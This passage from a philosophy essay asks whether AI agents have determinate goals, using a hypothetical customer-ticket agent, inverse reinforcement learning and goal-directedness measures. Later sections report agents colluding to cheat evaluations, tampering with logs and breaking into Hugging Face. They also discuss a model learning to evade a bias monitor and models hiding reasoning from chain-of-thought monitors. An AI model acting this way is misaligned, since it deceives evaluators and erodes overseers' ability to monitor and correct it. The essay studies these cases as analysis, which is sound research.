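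This concession matters a lot for goals, because what makes a state a goal rather than a belief is mainly how the system uses it. Adding information wouldn't help much with the ticket agent either, since solved problems and customers' statements went together throughout its training. A complete theory might therefore imply that A1 and A2 are equally good candidates for version two's goal and that nothing decides between them. Chalmers's argument gives us reason to think the theory would include whatever facts there are about a system's goals, but not that those facts always determine exactly one goal.

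A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, makes a related objection to thought logging. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy every constraint on interpreting an agent, and the log's contents would then depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or reject interpretationism. Chalmers could reject interpretationism, since thought logging doesn't require it, but doing so wouldn't by itself remove the indeterminacies left by use theories.

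### Why interpretationists treat a tie as real

Under interpretationism, a claim about what a system wants has to explain its behavior well, so merely saying that it wants something doesn't make it true. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation makes accurate predictions, makes them in many different circumstances, and is easy to use. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts very little, because nobody can say independently when an apple wants to fall. "She wants coffee" predicts much more, including that she will buy a cup, stop after a few, and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to predict a trip to a café.

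The argument from a tie between explanations to a tie in the facts goes like this:

1. A system has a goal if and only if attributing that goal explains its behaviour well, compared with the alternatives.
2. Its behaviour includes what it *would* do in situations that never arise.
3. Once we know all of that behaviour and how well each attribution explains it, there is nothing more to learn about what the system's goal is.
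4. If A1 and A2 explain the behaviour equally well, any reason to call A1 the agent's goal is an equally good reason to call A2 its goal.
5. So neither is *the* goal at the other's expense.

A representationalist would reject step 3, because an undiscovered internal state might determine the network's goal. Step 4 doesn't apply to version one, since A2 predicts all 100 of its closures. For the same reason, a tie on the first 10,000 tickets proves nothing for an interpretationist, who also counts the unstaged tickets.

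Version two is roughly a tie. A1 is right about 52 of the split tickets and A2 about 48, so A1 wins if accuracy on these tickets is all that matters. But A1 would have lost if three of the tickets had gone the other way, and it seems wrong for an agent's goal to depend on three line breaks. Lederman and Mahowald ask only that an explanation do *sufficiently* well on the three tests taken together, and a lead of four tickets is too small to matter much.

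An interpretationist can still say that version two has the loose aim of getting tickets resolved, which covers both A1 and A2, and that its more specific goal isn't fixed. That aim would then not explain its choices on split tickets, just as our beliefs and desires don't explain shivering or slips of the tongue.

Interpretationists have generally not seen ties as a problem. Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that two attributions could even give different predictions about the same person, each with some errors, with no deeper fact to determine which was right. This is close to version two. Donald Davidson thought that such indeterminacy did not make a person's mind vague or unreal, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers.

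Davidson's comparison with temperature scales is less comforting for the company. "It is above 50 degrees" can be true on one scale and false on the other, but we can ask which scale the speaker meant. "The agent has the goal we intended" is true on A1 and false on A2, and the company hasn't left out a scale that would settle the question.

Interpretationism would face a problem if two agents behaved identically on every possible ticket but reacted differently to further training. Suppose the same small adjustment to their weights turned one into a flatterer and left the other's behaviour unchanged. Many engineers would suspect the two had different goals all along. An interpretationist could count reactions to retraining as behaviour, which seems fair, but a system's internal structure would then matter much more than interpretationists usually suggest.

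### Lewis's reply to the possibility of a tie

David Lewis denied that a perfect tie was possible. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. As Chalmers notes, Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour as evidence. Lewis also includes Karl's physical history, the causal connections between his parts, and facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. Lewis's starting facts would already include all of version two's unstaged choices, so adding them can't fix its goal.

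The interpreter works out Karl's mind from these facts by applying constraints, such as that his beliefs should make sense given his evidence. Lewis held that if someone proved that two interpretations could satisfy all the known constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants, that would only show that we had not found all the constraints.

Lewis introduced this reply with "Credo", Latin for "I believe", and as it stands the reply is a statement of faith. No example could refute it, because Lewis would treat any apparent counterexample as evidence that a constraint was missing.

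There is a better argument available, though. Take an interpretation on which Karl wants coffee until midnight next Tuesday and mud from then on. It may fit everything he has done so far and satisfy the simplest constraints. We can all see that something is wrong with it, even if we can't state the rule it breaks, and this agreement is evidence that there is such a rule. Williams (2007) thinks that interpretationists can best answer a similar problem about the reference of words with Lewis's idea of "eligibility", which favours some interpretations over others that fit equally well. (It is often assumed that Lewis relied on the naturalness of meanings to do this, but Schwarz, in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, thinks the situation is far more complicated.)

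People who know all the facts about version two don't share a sense that A1 is absurd and A2 is sensible, or the reverse, and both are ordinary goals. So we have much less reason to expect a missing constraint here than in the case of coffee and mud.

Neither A1 nor A2 fits version two perfectly. Lewis treated separately the possibility that no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several come close in different ways. In a later postscript, *Radical Interpretation PS*, he accepts that conflict between eligible interpretations is a source of indeterminacy and offers two ways to describe Karl's attitudes when it happens. We can credit Karl only with what the interpretations agree on or, "more daringly", with everything that any of them assigns to him. On the cautious approach, version two aims to get tickets resolved in the loose sense, and we can't say more. On the daring approach,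 it has both A1 and A2. Either way, Lewis's framework seems to leave version two's goal unfixed.

The best evidence against Lewis's credo would be a system that two attributions fit perfectly, and a long search that found no constraint favouring either. Lewis could always reply that the search needs more time, but this reply would become less convincing as the search went on.

### Accepting several contents at once

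Bergman thinks philosophers should stop trying to get rid of indeterminacy in cases like the frog's. People who agree about the frog's anatomy, behaviour and evolution still disagree about whether it represents a speck, a fly or food, so they have no agreed answer to test their theories against. Bergman explains the disagreement by proposing that the frog's state has several contents and each side has noticed a different one. He calls this view "indeterminacy realism". It still rules out some contents, such as passing helicopters, which no one thinks the frog represents.

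Expert disagreement is usually weak evidence that a question has no single answer. It is somewhat stronger here because the experts don't seem to be missing any information about the frog. Davidson holds that each rival interpretation is a complete description of the same mind, whereas Bergman holds that a description of the frog's state is incomplete unless it lists all the contents.

Bergman's later paper *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) proposes two criteria for judging theories that allow a representation to have several contents. *Extensional adequacy* means accounting for the contents that people actually attribute to things. *Theoretical adequacy* means that contents can still do their usual jobs. Bergman lists three: setting a standard that a representation can fail to meet, making sense of the behaviour the representation produces, and being what it carries information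 about.

The frog does well on both criteria. Its tongue strike makes sense whether the frog's state represents a speck or an insect, because specks in its pond are usually insects. "Insect" makes better sense of the strike, but the state indicates specks more reliably, so we learn more from the two contents together than from either alone. This works because the contents complement each other, whereas a state with the contents "there is an insect" and "there is no insect" couldn't serve these purposes.

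The ticket agent meets the first criterion. An engineer who studies the reward would attribute A2 to the agent, a customer with a working refund would attribute A1, and Bergman can say that each has part of the truth. The second criterion is harder to meet. A1 and A2 complement each other on the 10,000 ordinary tickets, where they recommend the same actions. But on the failed refund, A1 fits carrying on and A2 fits closing the ticket. Together they would fit either choice equally well, so they don't explain the one the agent makes. The frog avoids this problem because it strikes in the same way whichever content we pick.

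On Bergman's approach, version two is unfixed because it has both goals. This is a little like having a mixed goal, but there is no weighting between A1 and A2 that the company could use to predict what to expect.

Bergman also describes what might show that a state has one content after all. A frog might learn to ignore specks just after hearing the pop of a BB gun, because the pellets are unpleasant to swallow. If its state represented specks, the frog would have got worse at noticing them. It is more natural to say that the state represented food all along and the frog has got better at recognising it. Bergman argues that a state's content becomes more definite as the state is involved in more learning and inference, and that this is why ordinary human beliefs are definite.

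The company could run a similar test, since language models can learn from what they read during a conversation. Suppose version two read in a note that several past customers had reported their problems solved but never received their money, and from then on it kept working on every ticket with a failed refund. This change is an improvement if its goal is A1 and a waste of effort if its goal is A2. The change would be evidence that the agent had A1 all along and had only needed a reminder. But the note might instead have given it a new goal, a possibility Peter Schulte raised about the learning frog.

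### Do language models have goals at all?

Some researchers would say that version two has no goal because no language model does. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without wanting anything. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea under the name "bibliotechnism" and defend it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with others might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because people supplied the words and grammar. Similarly, the ticket agent's apparent wish to help could be a pattern it took from people who did want to help.

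A different problem Lederman and Mahowald raise is that language models can invent a name for something and keep using it, though no earlier text could have given the name that meaning. On the standard view, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it, so they regard this as some evidence that models have intentions. A bibliotechnist could deny that the new names refer to anything.

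A simpler objection to bibliotechnism is that it makes version one of the ticket agent as goalless as version two, even though version one would close all 100 split tickets and A2 briefly explains why. The agent also looks for another way to pay a customer when the refund system is down, which a library doesn't do.

A more serious argument against attributing goals to language models is based on their behavior. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have pointed out that small changes in wording can lead to very different outputs, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the biggest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They add that current agents take their objectives from users' prompts and usually start each session without memories of the last. Raphaël Millière argues that alignment training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.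 An agent's apparent goals might therefore be a mix of habits from different stages of training and different instructions, with nothing to determine which takes priority.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies, neither of which helps much with version two. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, so a model playing chess has the goal of winning and no goal concerning the poem it wrote yesterday. Version two would then be 48 agents with A2 and 52 with A1. But each of these goals would explain only one choice on a split ticket, and the company couldn't predict which kind of agent would handle the next ticket. The second reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied outputs. A goal like that would presumably lead the agent to close tickets when customers say they are satisfied, but version two keeps more than half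 of those tickets open.

The evidence on the other side comes from longer tasks, and Goldstein and Levinstein find it suggestive but not decisive. Mei and colleagues had chatbots play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. One chatbot made more generous offers if it had previously been the player receiving them. Coding agents break a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails.

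Someone who denies that models have goals should change their mind if a model keeps bringing about the same outcome when its instructions are reworded and its usual methods are blocked. Conversely, according to Lederman and Mahowald, interpretationists would deny that a model had any beliefs if it answered every question inconsistently. Version two is far from that inconsistent, since it handles ordinary tickets competently, even though no goal explains which 48 of the split tickets it closes.

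## What do theorems and experiments show about AI goals?

Researchers have tried to infer AI systems' goals from behaviour and to find them inside real networks, and many of their results are discouraging. Most of these results show only that researchers don't know what a system's goal is, not that it has no definite goal. Some couldn't show the latter, because they rest on the assumption that there is a goal to find.

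### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses the reward and training produces the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step the agent takes, where s is the agent's current situation (its *state*), a is its action, and s′ is the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest total reward on average. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

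The algorithm has to assume something about how agents turn rewards into actions, such as that they always take the best action, or that they make mistakes but rarely ones that lose much reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human behaviour is far more complicated than this and doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

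Even if the assumption is correct, several reward functions usually fit the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate think we should expect this, since there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The observer can narrow the agent's reward function down to one group, called the feasible set, but can't tell which member of the group it is.

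One way to move from one member of the set to another is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ (phi) can be any function that assigns each state a number, as long as states where the task is over get zero. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving.

In a simplified version of the ticket agent's job, the agent can close a new ticket at once for a reward of 2, or it can investigate for no immediate reward, then fix the problem and close the ticket for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, closing at once is worth 2 and investigating is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should investigate. Let Φ be 5 for a new ticket, 20 for a ticket under investigation, and 0 for a closed one.

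| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| New ticket → closed at once | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −3 |
| New ticket → under investigation | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 |
| Under investigation → fixed and closed | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under R′, closing at once is worth −3 and investigating is worth 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4. Both totals have fallen by 5, so investigating is still better by 7. The 20 has no effect because the agent gains 18 when it starts the investigation and loses 20 one step later, which is worth 18 after discounting.

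Someone who read these numbers as motives would think that an agent with R wants to fix problems, and that an agent with R′ loves investigating them and hates fixing them. But the two agents would act in exactly the same way. They would still do so if they got new options, as long as the formula covered those too. For example, suppose the agents could abandon an investigation, for a reward of 0 under R. Under R′, the reward would be −20 for abandoning and −10 for finishing, so an agent with R′ would still finish.

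Interpretationists would presumably say that nothing makes R, rather than R′, the agent's real reward function. They might add that R and R′ are the same goal in different notation, like Davidson's two temperature scales. A representationalist could reply that the network might store one set of numbers and not the other. The mathematics is compatible with both views. The company can ignore the disagreement, because there is no split case between R and R′.

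### Differences that appear when the environment changes

Other reward functions in the feasible set are more dangerous. Suppose refunds go through 90% of the time when the agent presses the refund button. One reward function gives 10 when the refund goes through and 0 when it fails. Another gives 0 when the refund goes through and 90 when it fails. Pressing the button is worth 9 on average under both. If passing the ticket to a human colleague is worth 6, an agent with either reward function will press the button every time.

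Then the bank improves its system so that every refund arrives. The agent that values successful refunds still presses the button, which is now worth 10 to it, but the agent that values failed refunds passes the ticket on because the button is now worth nothing to it.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change "S′-redistribution", because it moves reward between possible next states (s′) without changing the average. They prove that an observer therefore has no guarantees about a new environment. If an action's effects have changed, then whatever average reward you pick, some reward function in the feasible set gives it to that action. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, which is a natural assumption for the ticket agent because A1, A2 and A3 all concern what happens after it acts.

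The theorem shows that such reward functions exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. A reward of 90 for failed refunds fits the data, but nobody would expect the ticket agent to have it. A1 and A2 are a more realistic pair. None of the 10,000 ordinary tickets left the problem unsolved but the customer satisfied, so the record doesn't limit how much the agent might value that outcome.

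This is ignorance, and a different experiment could remove it, just as staging a few failed refunds would for version one. Skalse and colleagues also show that some kinds of data give more information about the reward than others. If a judge compares short sequences of steps, and makes more mistakes when two sequences are close in value, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. Comparisons from a judge who never made mistakes would give less information, because the error rate shows *how much* better one sequence is.

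An observer who can design the agent's environments does even better. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that such experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always maximises its reward, and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet these conditions, and version two of the ticket agent clearly doesn't.

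### What if there is no true reward?

Skalse and colleagues begin their analysis with "Let R* be the true reward function". Skalse and Abate similarly want to recover an agent's "true intentions". Assuming that a true reward exists is reasonable for a program whose reward function someone wrote down, and perhaps for a person. But since their theorems depend on this assumption, they can't be evidence that an agent has no definite goal.

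Without that premise, the mathematics still shows which reward functions would lead to the same behaviour, whether or not any of them is the agent's own. But we can then conclude only that these reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, not that the observer can't find the true one. To conclude that nothing determines which is correct, we would need to add that they explain the behaviour equally well in every environment, and that only facts about behaviour could determine a goal. R and R′ meet the first condition, but A1 and A2 don't meet it for version one. Many philosophers reject the second condition.

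Inverse reinforcement learning can't show that an agent *has* a goal either. Every policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing what it would have done anyway. Even version two has such a reward function. An algorithm might return that function, or might treat the agent's choices on split tickets as mistakes. Engineers can also keep the whole feasible set of reward functions and choose whatever does best in the worst case, but that doesn't tell them whether any of those functions is correct.

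### A score for goals

We would learn more from a method that could show that a system has no goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows Dennett's interpretationism and proposes a score for how well a goal predicts what a system does, which can be zero.

The observer first proposes a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome according to how much the system is supposed to value it. The next step is to work out how systems with that utility function would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. Many policies may reach the same level, so the method uses the most random of them, to avoid building in extra assumptions. It then picks the level of competence that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. For a single choice between *n* options, the score is

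average of log(probability the model gave to the action taken) − log(1/*n*)

This measures how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese either to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model therefore gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69.

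A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because the score measures only how much the cheese helps predict what the mouse does. This would be a serious problem for the company, because A1 and A2 recommend opposite actions on the split tickets and so would always get the same score there, even for version one. A simple remedy, which MacDermott and colleagues mention, is to make the score negative when a system does worse than chance at achieving the proposed goal. Version one then gets 0.69 for A2 and −0.69 for A1. Version two gets about 0.0008 for A1 and −0.0008 for A2, so its choices on the split tickets are almost no evidence that it is pursuing either goal.

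A score near zero doesn't prove that a system has no goal because, as MacDermott and colleagues warn, the system may be pursuing something the observer never thought to measure. The score also depends on which situations come up, and A1 and A2 would both do very well on ordinary tickets. High scores can mislead too, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. Scoring a language model by the text it outputs would therefore be pointless.

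One of their experiments compares the score with a known reward. They built agents to reach a goal region in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agents towards it. When they enlarged the region, the agents' scores for the reward they were built to maximise fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that valued only those squares scored higher. An interpretationist might accept that the narrower goal explains these agents better. Before agreeing, I would want to see what the agents did with the nearest squares blocked, because the narrower goal gives them no reason to head for the others.

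### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure are technical. For example, if a grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random may behave identically. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every move ends in the same place. In both cases the score is zero however the mouse moves, which seems right, because its movements are no evidence of what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard think such problems would be easy to fix.

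The problem of granularity is harder. Suppose a mouse reliably goes to the cheese. Its goal might be to eat that piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. If a list of conditions describes a goal, adding another condition gives a slightly more specific alternative. For example, a player's goal might be to win a tennis match or to win it by a certain margin.

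An experimenter could answer many of these questions by swapping the cheese for a new piece, or feeding the mouse something else first, and seeing whether it still goes. But the list of possible conditions never ends, and at some point the mouse's behaviour and brain will probably stop supporting one description over the next. A mouse that has never encountered buffalo mozzarella, for example, may have no settled attitude to it. Granularity is therefore a good reason to think that goals are unfixed in their finer details. It doesn't show that they are unfixed in the respects that matter to us, and the company is asking about a large difference.

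Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. That limits what we can measure but is no reason to think the mice lack goals. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that a failed measurement may mean only that the framework is inadequate.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals are "not directly encoded" and that very different weights can serve the same goal. The second point is plausible, but the classifier's failure doesn't show that the weights leave the task undetermined. The weights determine how a network responds to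 every input, so running it on examples from both tasks should reveal which one it learned.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with a classifier that read a language model's internal activity. They trained some copies of a model on feedback about every token and others on feedback about only one or a few, on the theory that sparse feedback resembles having a distant goal. The classifier could tell the two groups apart even on a set of maths problems it had not seen. But it detected the kind of training, which may not amount to goal-directedness. They acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish.

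Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes the fit between a system and a model that someone chose. But that fit can still be objective, since anyone who uses the same variables and the same utility function will give the mouse a score of 0.19. The observer's choices can change which goal scores highest. If A2 beats A1 on every reasonable choice, as it does for version one on the split tickets, the choice doesn't affect which goal ranks higher. If the ranking changes from one choice to another and no choice is better than the others, that is evidence of an unfixed goal.

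### Looking at behaviour and internals together

Arghal and colleagues used grid experiments to study both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They made 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, some open and some close to mazes, and had the model attempt each one ten times. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the target. This counts against the idea that it was following a simple habit, such as preferring to move right.

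Arghal and colleagues also tested the useless key in grids with two equally short routes to the target, one of which passed the key. An agent that cared only about the target would have no reason to prefer either route. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the target slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol would help show whether that association explains the result or the model is drawn to any unusual object.

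To find out what the model believed about its surroundings, the researchers trained probes to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The best probe was correct about 70% of the time and produced a blurry map, but it usually placed the model and the target close to their true positions, with an average error of less than two steps even on the largest grids.

These maps helped to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. That is plausible, but the figure needs a comparison, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves would look right by chance even on an inaccurate map. The real grid also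 predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the maps did. The maps did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the target, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe of its internal activity could predict its next move 41.5% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 66.5%. Over the same period, the accuracy of reading the map from that activity fell from 75% to 60%. This fits the idea that the model turns a rough picture of the grid into a decision, but the researchers could not establish that it uses the picture. Altering the activity in a single layer of the network did not change the model's choices; they had to alter all the layers at once. The Othello experiment provided stronger evidence that a model uses its internal picture, because changing the encoded board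 changed the moves.

None of this is a reason to think the model's goal was indeterminate. The study shows more of what the model believes, which makes its goals easier to infer. But the probes only show where the model represents the target as being, not whether reaching it is the model's goal. The researchers took that goal from the instructions they had given the model.

### Why deception is hard to label

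Deception is a hard case because a system that strategically deceives someone must be trying to give them a false belief in order to achieve a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that testing a deception detector properly requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and that we don't have enough of them.

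It can be hard to tell a plan from a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and his co-authors suggest watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. They raise the same question about a language model that learned to assess loan applications from biased rewards. A monitor penalised the model for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically instead. It may have planned to fool the monitor or only picked up a habit. Its goal is unknown rather than indeterminate, since tests in other situations could favour one explanation.

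Role-play creates a different problem, because a model that says false things in a role may not be deceiving anyone. In one widely used test, researchers tell a model that it is a secret service agent and have it answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing its own stiff posture and calm expression. When researchers asked it who was likely to have written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who plays a liar is not lying, because the audience knows that it is fiction. It is less clear whether a model is lying when it plays a liar in a conversation with someone it may not believe exists. More tests could show how seriously the model takes the scene, but we might still have to decide whether to call its answer deception.

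Prompts can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was being honest when it said so. By contrast, models playing characters in the secret service test and similar tests nearly always dropped the act when the researchers told them to stop.

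The paper's clearest claim about an absence of fact is in a footnote. Smith and his co-authors think that when several slightly different sets of beliefs and goals predict a system's behaviour equally well wherever it matters, there may be no "ground truth" about which set is right. For example, someone arrives at work and says that they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. But this is again a matter of granularity, and the footnote adds that beliefs are not meaningless just because we can state them only so precisely. We can be sure that this person doesn't believe the keycard is in their hand. Likewise, a model might have no exact belief about how its lie will work and still definitely be lying.

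### A motive for OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from the research group Redwood Research. After working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, they concluded instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' answers.

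They based this on what the agents had been working on. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by tampering with logs. The attack grew out of this work. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* adds that much of the discussion was about passing supposedly impossible tasks. Knowing how the scorer worked could help with every task, while stolen solutions would be little help with a task that has none.

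This is good evidence about the agents' immediate aim, and both explanations concern matters of fact. A file of solutions and a file with the scorer's code would make a natural split case, and investigators could check which one the agents looked for. The agents' ultimate goals are harder to determine. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it expected to benefit later. The investigators' finding doesn't settle whether the agents wanted high scores, wanted to help one another, or shared no single further goal.

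### Losing access to a model's reasoning

Investigations like this are much easier when models write down what they are thinking. The deception paper notes that a transcript is usually easy to label if the model states its intention to deceive, but that future models might deceive people without stating it. This evidence is now getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are declining faster than they expected.

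The institute measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models managed problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed ones that would take about 40. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without instructions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from studies of how training affects both abilities. OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent.

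These findings concern what we can observe about a model's goal, which needn't become less definite when the model stops writing down its reasoning. Suppose version one of the ticket agent used to write "the customer is happy, so I can close this" before closing a ticket. If it now closes the same tickets without writing anything, its goal is still A2, but the company has lost its easiest way of finding that out. The exception would be an agent whose choices depended on writing the sentence, because removing the sentence might change what the agent did. The company would have to stage split tickets to find out which kind of agent it had.

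## Is "this model is aligned" true or false if its goal is not fixed?

An agent with a definite goal that nobody has discovered is either aligned or not, even though the company doesn't know which. It is less clear whether an agent with an unfixed goal is aligned, and the answer depends partly on what "aligned" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between a standard and the thing that has to meet it. Two people who disagree about whether a system is aligned may be using different standards, but they may also disagree about whether the standard applies to the system's goal, its measurable behaviour, or its effects once people use it.

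### Three readings of "aligned"

On the **intended-goal** reading, the agent is aligned if its goal is the one its developers meant it to have. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives a well-known definition of this kind, in which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned system can still make mistakes. If it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it believes they like apples, it is still trying to do what they want. An unfixed goal causes the most trouble for this reading, because the reading compares the intended goal with *the* goal of the system. Version two of the ticket agent, which would close 48 of the 100 split tickets and keep working on 52, has no goal specific enough to compare.

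On the **acceptable-goal** reading, a model is aligned if its developers could accept its goal. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a glossary on the Alignment Forum, defines "intent alignment" roughly this way. By its definition, a system is intent aligned if people would not judge any of its actions bad were it to pursue its apparent objective without mistakes. An unfixed goal is a problem on this reading only if at least one of the candidates is unacceptable. If nothing settled whether an agent wanted problems solved or wanted them solved politely, the company would have no reason to care. Version two is worse, because pursuing A2 (the customer says the problem is solved) would mean closing tickets for customers who never got their money.

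Whether a goal is acceptable can also depend on the agent's abilities. One commenter on the glossary gives the example of a robot whose goal is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea.

The **acceptable-conduct** reading defines alignment without reference to goals: an agent is aligned across a stated range of situations if it would act acceptably in all of them. Both versions of the ticket agent are aligned across the 10,000 ordinary tickets. Neither is aligned across the 100 split tickets, where version one gets every ticket wrong and version two gets 48 wrong. These statements are true even though version two's goal is indeterminate. They would be indeterminate only if the agent's dispositions were indeterminate too.

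A claim about conduct can be definite but hard to check. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Agarwal that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple kind of neural network has a given alignment property on every possible input. This means nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such networks. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out checking a particular network over a narrow range of inputs.

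Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, take a statistical approach. They replace a single training objective with a collection of specific requirements, then ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones. They work out how much independent testing is needed for rigorous evidence about the kinds of requirement the collection represents. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and that choice still depends on the intended goal.

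### If there is a fact that nobody knows

The remaining difficulties mostly concern the intended-goal reading. Version one's goal is A2, so "it is aligned" is false, and a developer who says it after watching the agent handle 10,000 tickets well has made a factual mistake. If the agent's goal had been A1 (the problem is solved), the claim would have been true, but the developer wouldn't have known it, because the evidence fitted A2 just as well.

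Epistemicists would say that "it is aligned" is also either true or false of version two, depending on where the hidden boundary of the word "goal" falls. On their view, the developer could not find out which by experimenting on the agent, and the mistake is to claim to know, because nobody could.

### Russell and the missing goal

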